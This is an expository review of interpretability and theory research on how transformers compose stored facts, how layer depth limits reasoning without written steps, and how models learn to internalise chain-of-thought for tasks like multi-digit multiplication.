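Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on questions about 1,000 to 250,000 invented people. Each person had 17 relationships and four other properties, such as a birth city. The main models had four layers. The researchers used ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question and trained the models until they had almost stopped improving, usually after about 10 million steps.

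How much a model has stored depends on which method it uses. Suppose it gives the right answer to a two-hop question a probability of 1/4. If it stores answers separately, it lacks 2 bits about that answer. If it looks up two facts, it could get each one right with a probability of 1/2, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It would then lack about 1 bit per fact. The researchers subtracted the missing information from the total that each method requires to estimate how much the model had stored. For the method the models use, this estimate should approach their known capacity.

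The results for models that answered directly best fitted the assumption that each fact was stored twice. On that assumption, the amount stored came close to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as the models learned nearly everything in the data. Storing each fact once was a better fit for models that wrote out the intermediate person, because they knew more than they had room to store twice.

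The fit is only approximate. On one-hop questions alone, the models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter, although earlier runs with different settings came closer to 2. Johnston and colleagues note that they tested two assumptions at once, one about capacity and one about the method. They also tested a limited range of sizes, converted answer probabilities into stored facts with a crude approximation, and got less consistent results from models with 12 layers.

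These uncertainties hardly affect the case against separately stored answers. A model that knows all the answers and stores 2 bits per parameter under the two-copy formula would have to store about 17 under the formula for separate answers, far above any measured capacity. Distinguishing two copies from one is harder, because one copy stored at 1 bit per parameter would give the same measurement. The one-copy explanation is less likely, though, because the models that wrote out the intermediate person stored one copy at close to the full density.

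### Leaving facts out of the two-hop questions

Johnston and colleagues also tested the three methods by leaving certain questions out of training, though the models still saw every fact in a one-hop question. The table shows which method should let a model answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" in each case.

| What training left out | Separate answers | Two copies | One copy, used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
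| Only this question | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Every two-hop question that begins with Bob's mother | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Every two-hop question that ends with Carol's boss | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The models that answered directly matched the predictions in the two-copy column. They could answer new questions only if each fact had already appeared in the same position in other two-hop questions. If they had learned that Carol works for Mary from a one-hop question, they couldn't use that fact for the second hop.

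The results for models that wrote out the intermediate person matched the one-copy column less closely. These models always succeeded when training had left out the second-hop fact, but never when it had left out the first person from all two-hop questions. For other omissions, some runs succeeded and others failed. Writing out the intermediate step therefore makes it possible to reuse a fact, but the model still has to learn to do so. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the models had also learned which names usually appear in which position, which sometimes overrode the correct procedure.

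Linear probes were much less informative. They read the intermediate person from the hidden states barely better than an arbitrary relationship of the first person. The results were no better for models that seemed to combine facts than for models that seemed to memorise, even though the two groups clearly differed in how much they could store and which new questions they could answer.

### Small models that never learn to combine facts

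The models that memorised had trained on people with only four relationships and four other properties, so each person had four times as many different two-hop questions as one-hop questions. The training data contained ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, so each particular two-hop question appeared 10/4 = 2.5 times as often as each one-hop question. With 17 relationships, it appeared only 10/17, or about 0.6, times as often.

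These models learned little about the single facts and couldn't answer any type of held-out question. The amount they had stored matched the formula for storing answers separately. Johnston and colleagues think the models first memorised answers to the frequent two-hop questions and then ran out of capacity. The models could have answered more questions by storing the facts instead, but learning the facts would initially have meant losing some of the memorised answers, so training never reached that solution.

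A model that is too small to store every answer can therefore memorise the ones that fit and get the rest wrong, instead of finding a more compact method.

### How the higher layers get their copy

In a model with plenty of capacity, the second copy can form very slowly. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 facts about each of 2,000 invented entities, 40,000 in total. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions left out 5% of them. In one run, the data contained 7.2 two-hop questions for each remaining fact.

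After about 14,000 steps, the model answered nearly all its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions. Its accuracy on the new questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training, which is another example of grokking. Its accuracy on questions that combined two of the reserved facts stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

More two-hop questions per fact made the model learn to combine facts sooner. With 18 per fact, it answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished learning the training questions. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed made no difference.

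The storage formulas suggest that the model switched from memorising answers to combining facts because combining takes less storage. To memorise the training data, it would have to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. To combine facts, it needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 entries. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, seems to favour the more compact method, and increasing the penalty made the switch happen sooner. Lack of room can't have forced the switch, because the model's layers have roughly 57 million parameters, enough at 2 bits each to hold the larger set about 30 times over.

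Using the logit lens and activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers identify the bridge entity by layer 5 and the higher layers use it to find the answer. On questions about the reserved facts, the lower layers still identified the bridge entity, but the higher layers failed because they hadn't stored those facts, having never needed them during training.

A comparison task supports this explanation. The model had to work out, for example, which of two people is older. This also takes two facts, but the model doesn't need either one to look up the other, so its lower layers can retrieve both at once. After long training, the model could make such comparisons even with facts it had seen only on their own.

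It is less clear that grokking itself is what matters. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studies transformers that share parameters between layers. It finds that, on questions like those in training, these models follow the same reasoning path before and after grokking. It also finds that a model can grok without learning to combine facts this way.

### Why knowing the second fact isn't enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but tested each hop separately. Accuracy eventually improved when only the first hop used a reserved fact, but the model never learned to answer when the second hop used one. Johnston and colleagues' models failed in both cases, perhaps because they were much smaller and had little spare capacity.

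Training on single-fact questions doesn't store the fact in the higher layers because the lower layers look it up first. For "Who is Carol's boss?", the lower layers have found Mary by layer 5, and the higher layers only have to turn that result into the word "Mary". To test this, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the final hidden state from the one after layer 5 with a linear formula. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the higher layers still had to find the answer.

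They then trained the higher layers further on the reserved facts, using hidden states as inputs instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on questions with a reserved second hop rose substantially. This is strong evidence that the higher layers had lacked the facts, at least in a form they could use.

### Do large language models have the same problem?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the problem in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned real facts from ordinary text. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model still answered correctly without the song title or without the word "performer", because the model might have been using a shortcut.

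Researchers read a hidden state by inserting it into another prompt that asked the model to describe what the state represented. At the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine", this method revealed the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in early layers. The final answer tended to appear in later layers, at the last token.

The researchers compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew both facts separately. In the smaller Llama 3, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. This suggests that the model sometimes finds the bridge entity too late to use it. But the delay was tiny in another model, and in two others the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong, so lateness can't explain every failure.

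Biran and colleagues then copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it a second chance to use the facts in its lower layers. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token, at least one such copy produced the right answer. These figures probably overstate how many failures come from the order of the layers, because a 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of layers to try and only one had to succeed. Copying the state back also gives the model extra computation.

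A model may have already seen the answer to a question about real people. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of facts, with each question in 30 wordings. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

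On the other 243 pairs, the models could recall the individual facts and usually answered the two-hop question correctly when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

Balesni and colleagues tried to put the facts in the right order inside the network by training only the lower layers of Llama 3 8B on the first-hop facts and only a set of higher layers on the second-hop facts, but accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest this may be because the higher layers had learned where Hay was born from text that contained Hay's name, but in a two-hop question they receive only the hidden state that the first lookup produces. Balesni and colleagues also suspect that a representation suited to writing "Hay" may not be suited to looking up facts about Hay.

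The models did better when both facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. When the facts shared a training document, though, a model could learn to link Russ directly to Showing.

A better test combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B, for instance, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked it who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing any steps. It could recall the real fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall the real one.

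Nadia is invented, so the model can't have memorised the answer or relied on a shortcut from its original training. It must have combined the two facts. The original training may have made facts about Scala available in higher layers, because ordinary text mentions Scala in many contexts. Balesni and colleagues don't settle why the model succeeds when the second fact is real but fails when it is invented.

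### Three and four hops

A model that looks up one fact after another may need a separate copy of the facts for each lookup, so its storage would grow in proportion to the number of lookups. The training data it needs can grow much faster.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture on facts about 500 people, each with 20 relationships. They divided the people into five groups, and every relationship led from one group to the next. Every question started with one of the 100 people in the bottom group, so there were 100 × 20^k possible k-hop questions. The table shows the smallest tested amount of training data that gave at least 80% accuracy on new questions.

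| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The model's accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% after training on a million questions to 100% after training on two million. Each additional hop required ten times as much training data, but that data made up a smaller share of all the possible questions.

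The main difficulty is the number of ways to combine relationships. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relationship for each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the model to learn four-hop reasoning. Training on easier questions first also helped. A model that learned two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of two million.

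By swapping hidden states between questions, the researchers found that the model looked up the facts layer by layer. The result of the first hop mattered most in the first layer, that of the second hop in the next two layers, and later results in higher layers. They also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

Here p is the precision in bits, d is the number of values in a hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads, which compute attention in parallel within a layer. The proof assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the person in the question, and it applies to the hardest sets of relationships.

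For a fixed design, the bound grows linearly but extremely slowly with the number of hops. The smallest GPT-2 has hidden states of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads. At 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for questions with more than about 1.2 million hops. The evidence that each hop takes extra layers at practical sizes therefore comes from the experiments, not from this bound.

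### Running the same layers twice

Looped models seem to solve the storage problem because they can use the same parameters for both hops, so one copy of each fact could be enough. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* reports that looping doesn't increase how many bits a model can store, however.

Early results were encouraging. When Wang and colleagues made the bottom four and top four layers of their model share parameters, the model slowly learned to combine the reserved facts. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single layer can solve a chained lookup task called p-hop if it runs enough times, although their proof doesn't show that training will find the solution.

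Zhang and colleagues trained a similar looped model. It correctly answered 84% of questions in which both facts were reserved, while the standard model stayed near chance. The looped model correctly answered 66% of questions built from real facts.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, used a harder test with two separate worlds of 500 entities each. Their looped model learned single facts from both worlds but two-hop questions from only one. It answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about that world but only 8.3% of those about the other. Compared with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training included fewer two-hop questions per fact, and none of them involved the other world's entities.

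The model had found the correct bridge entity, since the logit lens gave it a probability of almost 1 after the first run in both worlds. But the hidden state pointed in a rather different direction from the embedding that represents the entity as an input word, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The layers had learned to look up facts starting from embeddings, so on the second run they received the right entity in a form they had not learned to use.

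Fu and colleagues tested this by blending the hidden state with the embedding of the entity it most strongly predicted. A roughly equal blend raised accuracy in both worlds to nearly 100% without further training, so the facts were already available for the second hop. The DiscoLoop design builds in this correction by adding the embedding of the predicted word to the hidden state after each run.

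This makes the bridge entity explicit inside the network, in much the same form as a written word, although the model doesn't write it out. Balesni and colleagues had tried to push an ordinary model's hidden states towards such embeddings, but the model didn't learn to do this for new questions.

Ordinary language-model training makes the problem harder. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used the same two worlds but wrote the facts as short sentences. They compared training on the answers alone with training on every word, the usual method for language models. Under both methods, a standard model, a plain looped model and DiscoLoop all correctly answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the world they had seen only as single facts.

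DiscoLoop probably failed because its second run could copy the answer found on the first, so training on single facts no longer trained the lookup that the second hop needs. Zhang and Chen's looped design, Baton, passes the bridge entity to the second run as an embedding, and two of its three versions also prevent this copying. Those two versions reached 98% to 100% when trained on answers alone.

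When Zhang and Chen trained these two versions on every word, one failed completely. After "Bob's mother's", the next word is a relationship such as "boss", so training pushes the hidden state at that point to predict "boss" rather than "Carol". When they removed only this prediction from training, that version's accuracy peaked at 81% to 98%, though it later fell. The other version finds the bridge entity in a separate stream of hidden states that doesn't have to predict the next word. Its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% but ended between 14% and 86%, depending on the run. Even as accuracy fell, the model could still recall both facts, but it failed to combine them.

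The evidence for larger looped models is less direct. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and compared it with an ordinary model of the same size. After equal training, the looped model scored 80.6% on SciQ, a science test that mostly requires recall, and the ordinary model scored 73.2%. On school maths, they scored about 10% and 2%. However, the maths test allowed written steps, and neither test shows whether the looped model stored its facts once or twice.

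*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* provides better evidence that looped models use intermediate results. Its smaller models repeatedly run a block of four layers to answer long chains of questions about stored facts. The bridge entities became readable in the expected order. In one model, swapping one bridge entity for another at a single token changed the later entities and the final answer. As a control, the researchers inserted the same entity, taken from a question that had reached it through a different relationship, and the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

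One of these models reached 80% accuracy on six-hop questions after running its block only twice. If it looked up every fact in turn, it must have completed about three hops per run. Some facts would then have to be available in more than one layer of the block, so a looped model may still store them more than once.

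## When steps must be written down: the limit of depth

A looped model can take more steps by reusing the same parameters, so the number of steps a network can take is separate from how much it can store. Some problems seem to need more sequential operations as the question gets longer. An ordinary transformer with plenty of parameters could still have too few layers to solve them, however wide those layers are.

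### Rearranging five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a list of instructions rearranges them. The instruction 2 3 1 4 5 means that place 1 gets the cup from place 2, place 2 gets the cup from place 3, and place 3 gets the cup from place 1. It turns A B C D E into B C A D E. If the next instruction is 2 1 4 3 5, the row becomes C B D A E.

Following such a list takes very little storage. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and there are 120 possible instructions, so a table of the result of every possible step has 14,400 entries and takes up about 100,000 bits. A model with 50,000 parameters could hold it at 2 bits per parameter. If the model writes down the new arrangement after every instruction, it can reuse this table for a list of any length.

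A model that writes no intermediate steps has to fit all of them into its layers. It can save layers by repeatedly combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, as in the earlier example with swapped cups, which takes 7 rounds for 100 instructions and 20 for a million. Because longer lists need more rounds, a network with a fixed number of layers can't handle a long enough list this way. Other methods can track three or four cups in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list, but nobody knows such a method for five cups, and most theorists believe none exists.

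Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained transformers on this problem. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers. Networks with few layers solved the problem when they wrote out the arrangement after each instruction.

Written steps also give a network more to learn from during training, which alone might explain the improvement. To check, the researchers trained other networks to predict every intermediate arrangement without letting them read their predictions back. These networks failed on the cups too, although the same training worked for adding numbers modulo 7, a task that a network can do in parallel. So on the cups, the networks needed to read the steps back as well as learn from them.

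### Transformers as shallow circuits

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to find out what a fixed number of layers can do. A circuit consists of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

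TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with MAJORITY gates can solve when their depth stays constant as the input length n grows and their size grows only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how researchers showed that transformers fall into this class. They replaced each part of each layer with a small circuit and joined the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the combined circuit is also fixed. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages over all the tokens.

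This result assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have about log n bits of precision. If the precision stays fixed while the input grows, the transformer can compute only what circuits without MAJORITY gates can, a smaller class called AC⁰. For long enough inputs, it then can't compute whether a light switch is on after many flips.

Written steps remove the limit on depth. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T steps can carry out any circuit with T gates. For example, one gate might compute NOT x₁, and a second might compute the AND of that result and x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The positional encoding at each step specifies which gate comes next and where its inputs are. Attention fetches those inputs, and the feed-forward network computes the gate's output. Each written value is fed back in at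 the first layer, so the model can use all its layers to compute the next gate.

A few written steps don't help much, though. If each step is one bit, ten steps allow only 1,024 possible texts. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one whose steps are all correct. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that when the number of steps grows only in proportion to log n, the transformer stays in the same complexity class as one that writes no steps.

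In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that many sequential problems may require a number of steps proportional to the input's length. That many steps are enough for every task an automaton can do, including the cup task. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

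According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed that evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving linear equations modulo a prime are at least as hard for shallow circuits as the cup problem. Transformers can solve both if they write out intermediate steps.

### Proofs, conjectures and long inputs

Several of these results depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026.

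| Claim about a transformer with a fixed number of layers | Status |
|---|---|
| With fixed precision and no written steps, it can't track a light switch on long inputs | Proved |
| With log n precision and no written steps, it can't track five cups on long inputs | Follows if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve |
| With log n precision and no written steps, it can't solve every problem in P | Follows if TC⁰ is smaller than P |
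| With T written steps, it can carry out any circuit of T gates | Proved |
| With polynomially many written steps, it can solve every problem in P | Proved |

The positive results are therefore more certain than the negative ones. If TC⁰ turned out to equal P, a wide enough transformer could solve all of these problems without writing out intermediate steps.

Li and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of the TC⁰ limit assume a transformer adds up a long list of numbers exactly and rounds only the total, while real hardware rounds after every addition. They prove that the limit holds with this step-by-step rounding for numbers with a fixed decimal point. For the floating-point numbers that language models use, they leave the question open when precision grows with the input.

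All the negative results also concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a maximum input length. A model with 93 layers, such as Kimi K3, could in principle do 23 rounds of combining instructions in pairs if each round took four layers. That would cover about 8 million instructions, more than most models can read at once. The theory therefore gives no reason why such a model couldn't track five cups in practice. Li and colleagues' small networks may have failed at particular lengths partly because of the method they learned in training.

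The limit is much tighter for problems whose steps can't be merged. Li and colleagues also tested networks on computing the output of an arbitrary circuit, where each gate may depend on the one before it. No known general method does this in far fewer rounds than the circuit has layers of gates. If each round takes at least one layer of the network, 93 layers allow at most 93 rounds, which would be too few for a chain of a few hundred gates.

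### Depth matters only because size is limited

Any problem with inputs of a fixed length can be solved by a circuit only a few levels deep that works as a lookup table. Each input that should give the answer 1 has its own group of gates to detect it, and an OR gate combines the results. However, the number of gates can grow exponentially with the length of the input. For 100 instructions to rearrange five cups, the circuit would have to distinguish 120^100, or about 10^208, different lists of instructions.

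A network can also combine the table and the step-by-step method, using more storage to need less depth. The table for combining two instructions has 14,400 entries, the one for three has 1.7 million, and the one for five has 25 billion. With the five-instruction table, a network could handle 100 instructions in 3 rounds, instead of the 7 it needs with the two-instruction table. But even an enormous increase in parameters saves only a few rounds, because each further instruction makes the table 120 times bigger. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could store the table for five instructions but not the one for six.

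Depth matters because parameters are limited. If they weren't, a network could look up any answer, however few layers it had. Since they are, it has to compute the answers to long problems, and the number of layers restricts how it can do that.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, study models that predict one symbol at a time and let the number of parameters grow with the length of the text. If it can grow exponentially, a model can reproduce any pattern by storing a tree with a branch for every possible text. Looking up a text takes only as many steps as the text has symbols. This works even for patterns that no computer program could generate, because the parameters can contain the answers.

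A model's parameters are "compact" if their number grows only polynomially with input length. This restriction makes some patterns impossible to learn, such as those in logical puzzles like "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)". Checking a proposed solution is easy, but some predictions of the next symbol depend on whether any solution exists, which can be very hard to determine. Under a standard conjecture (that NP is not contained in P/poly), no compact model that spends polynomial time on each prediction can get all of them right, however much data or computing power is used in training.

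The result limits the total computation per symbol, so it applies to both recurrent networks and transformers. It doesn't show that a model needs more layers. But like the argument from size, it relies on the restriction on parameters to rule out a lookup table, the only method that would always work.

### Measuring the depth of actual models

Results about ever longer inputs don't give a figure for a particular model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose a measure called opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read, such as a written token. They define the depth of a network f as

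depth(f) = the smallest value, over all allowed circuits that compute f, of the circuit's longest path

The gates in these circuits handle whole numbers or fractions, not just 0 and 1. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a simple function to one number. A circuit's size must be polynomial in the network's parameter count, which rules out the giant lookup table.

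Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a parameter (1 step) and sets negative results to zero (1 step). All four units do this at the same time, so the layer takes 2 steps. In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers in parallel (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and sets negative results to zero (1 step). The output unit also multiplies four numbers in parallel (1 step) and adds them in two rounds (2 steps). The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

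Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with publicly available parameters.

| Model | Upper bound on depth at the longest input |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest of these models has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. For the 27B model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds only 20 operations. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same thing.

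*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) defines a variant in which each gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. A table for lists of just 13 cup instructions would need more entries than that. The paper counts output as readable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output at that point in its original training, and its developers have not added new symbols or made it treat the output as another kind of data.

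By this measure, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. Most of the difference comes from the conventions for counting depth, since more powerful gates compute more per step. The absolute numbers therefore mean little by themselves and can be compared only with figures calculated in the same way.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

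depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values in a hidden state, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width adds only four operations per layer.

Among open models, depth has grown roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters (those that process any one token), so ten times as many active parameters come with about 1.8 times the depth. No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it up in the same way, depth would double every three to four years.

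Changing the architecture could increase depth much faster. Running all the layers k times before each token multiplies depth by k, and feeding hidden states back for 1,000 steps multiplies it by 1,000. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Both measures describe how much sequential computation an architecture allows, not how much reasoning a model does. Adding up a thousand products takes about ten operations in sequence, but these aren't ten steps of thought. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, for example, about 12,200 of the sequential operations come from a repeated rescaling procedure that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition, because the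 procedure can't do any reasoning that would be a concern.

Depth also doesn't depend on what a network has learned, so an untrained copy of Gemma 3 would have the same bounds as the trained model.

### Multiplication without written steps

Long multiplication shows that transformers can struggle to learn a computation even when their architecture should allow it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers is in TC⁰, as Li and colleagues mention, so a fixed number of layers should be enough in principle if they are wide enough. Yet transformers are notoriously bad at learning to multiply without writing out their working.

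Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a way to teach models to answer without writing out the steps. They began with a model trained to write every step. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408, with the digits of each number reversed so that the units came first. They then removed the steps from the training examples, a few tokens at a time from the beginning, until the model had to go straight from the question to the answer.

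They did this with GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. The table shows its accuracy on new problems.

| Digits in each number | Trained on answers only | Writes out all steps | Steps gradually removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The full working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens, and the final model wrote none of them. It can't have memorised the answers, because it trained on about 808,000 of the 8 × 10^17 possible problems. It still wrote the product one digit at a time, so it had up to 18 forward passes instead of one, and each pass could use the digits already written.

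The model trained only on answers had the same architecture and number of parameters as the one that succeeded, so its failure can't be due to too few parameters or layers. There are parameter settings with which the model can multiply nine-digit numbers, but ordinary training didn't find them.

With gradual removal, a 12-layer model learned to multiply five-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. An earlier experiment, in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), used a different training method and reached 96% with a 24-layer model but only 10% with a 12-layer one. The later result shows that 12 layers were not too few for the task.

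Each time tokens are removed, the task changes to one the model hasn't been trained on, and its error jumps. Deng and colleagues reset part of the training algorithm's memory at each removal, and occasionally removed extra tokens early so that the change was less abrupt. On seven-digit numbers, leaving out either measure made the results worse, as did removing tokens twice as fast or from the end of the working.

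Gradually removing the steps also has limits. When multiplying 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't absorb all the steps. When it still wrote out some of them, it was more than 70% accurate and ran four times as fast as with the full working. On the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, a larger model, Mistral 7B, got 51% right after gradual removal, compared with 38% when trained on answers only and 68% when it wrote out its steps. Word problems vary much more than multiplication, so there may be no single procedure for the model to absorb.

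### Inside a network that learned to multiply

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, repeated the experiment with the smallest transformer for which it worked, so that they could examine it closely. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and it multiplied four-digit numbers. With gradual removal it got every test problem right. With standard training it got about 1% right, and so did a network with 12 layers. (GPT-2 Small's 29% on the same task may be higher because it had already trained on ordinary text and saw ten times as many multiplication problems.)

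The researchers looked for a running sum that determines each digit of the answer. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the units at position 0, then

running sum at position k = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1

At each position, the network writes the last digit of the running sum and carries the rest. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the network writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

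A linear probe could read these running sums much more accurately from the network that had learned to multiply than from the one that hadn't. The attention patterns suggest how the successful network gets them. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores a blend of the two in a token's hidden state. In the second layer, the network retrieves the pairs it needs for the next digit from the hidden states of earlier tokens. For the hundreds digit of a four-digit multiplication, for example, it retrieves a₂ and b₀, a₁ and b₁, and a₀ and b₂, along with what it needs for the carry.

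The network trained only on answers quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third. It never learned the four in the middle, which depend on the most pairs of digits. It still got about 80% of individual digits right, but hardly ever got a whole product right. Its error stopped falling because small changes to its parameters no longer brought it closer to the right method.

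To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues trained another two-layer network on answers only, but also trained it so that a linear formula could read the running sum from two of its attention heads at each digit. This network reached 99% accuracy, which is good evidence that two layers are enough for the task and that standard training fails because it doesn't discover the useful intermediate results. The result is weaker evidence about the network trained by gradual removal, because the researchers didn't swap one running sum for another in that network to see whether the answer changed.

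### A tiny network with thousands of steps

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication is hard because the numbers are written in a line and processed with a fixed number of layers, not because distant digits affect each other. Wei instead put the product of every pair of binary digits into a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. Repeating the update moves the products into one column and passes the carries along it.

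After training on numbers of two to six bits, the network made no errors when tested on multiplying numbers of up to 4,096 bits, though the test included only 50 pairs at each of the larger sizes. It needed 18 updates for 16 bits and 4,106 for 4,096 bits. Larger numbers required more sequential steps but no more parameters, whereas a lookup table would need more entries but no more steps.

The network only had to learn to shift, add and carry, because the grid already contains all the digit products and training supplied the correct next state of the grid at each step. A transformer with 6,625 parameters learned the same single update perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the update on grids larger than those in training. Wei's result therefore shows that a very small network can multiply if it can take enough steps, but not that a language model would find this method on its own.

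### How written steps move into the layers

Researchers still only partly understand why gradual removal works. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that it can succeed, for a simpler task than multiplication. The input is a row of n bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of bits in a secret set of k are switched on. The network has to learn from examples which bits are in the set.

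This is very hard to learn from answers alone. There are about 145 million ways to choose the 16 secret bits from 30, and a solution that gets 15 of them right predicts the answer no better than guessing, so training gets no signal that it is close. Earlier researchers had proved that the usual training methods can't learn the task from answers with a reasonable number of examples, even though a network could easily represent the solution.

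Written steps break the problem into pieces that a network can learn separately. The steps combine the secret bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, forming a tree with log₂ k levels. Huang and colleagues first train the network with the whole tree visible, and its first layer learns to combine pairs of bits. They then hide the lowest level of results. The first layer can already compute those, so the second layer only has to learn to combine them. Each further stage hides another level and trains another layer. They prove that a network with log₂ k layers learns the task this way from a polynomial number of examples.

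In their experiment, a four-layer network learned in four stages to solve the case with 30 bits and a secret set of 16, and it got every validation example right. In each layer, attention settled on the two values that the written working would have combined at that level, so the network was carrying out the same steps internally, in the same order.

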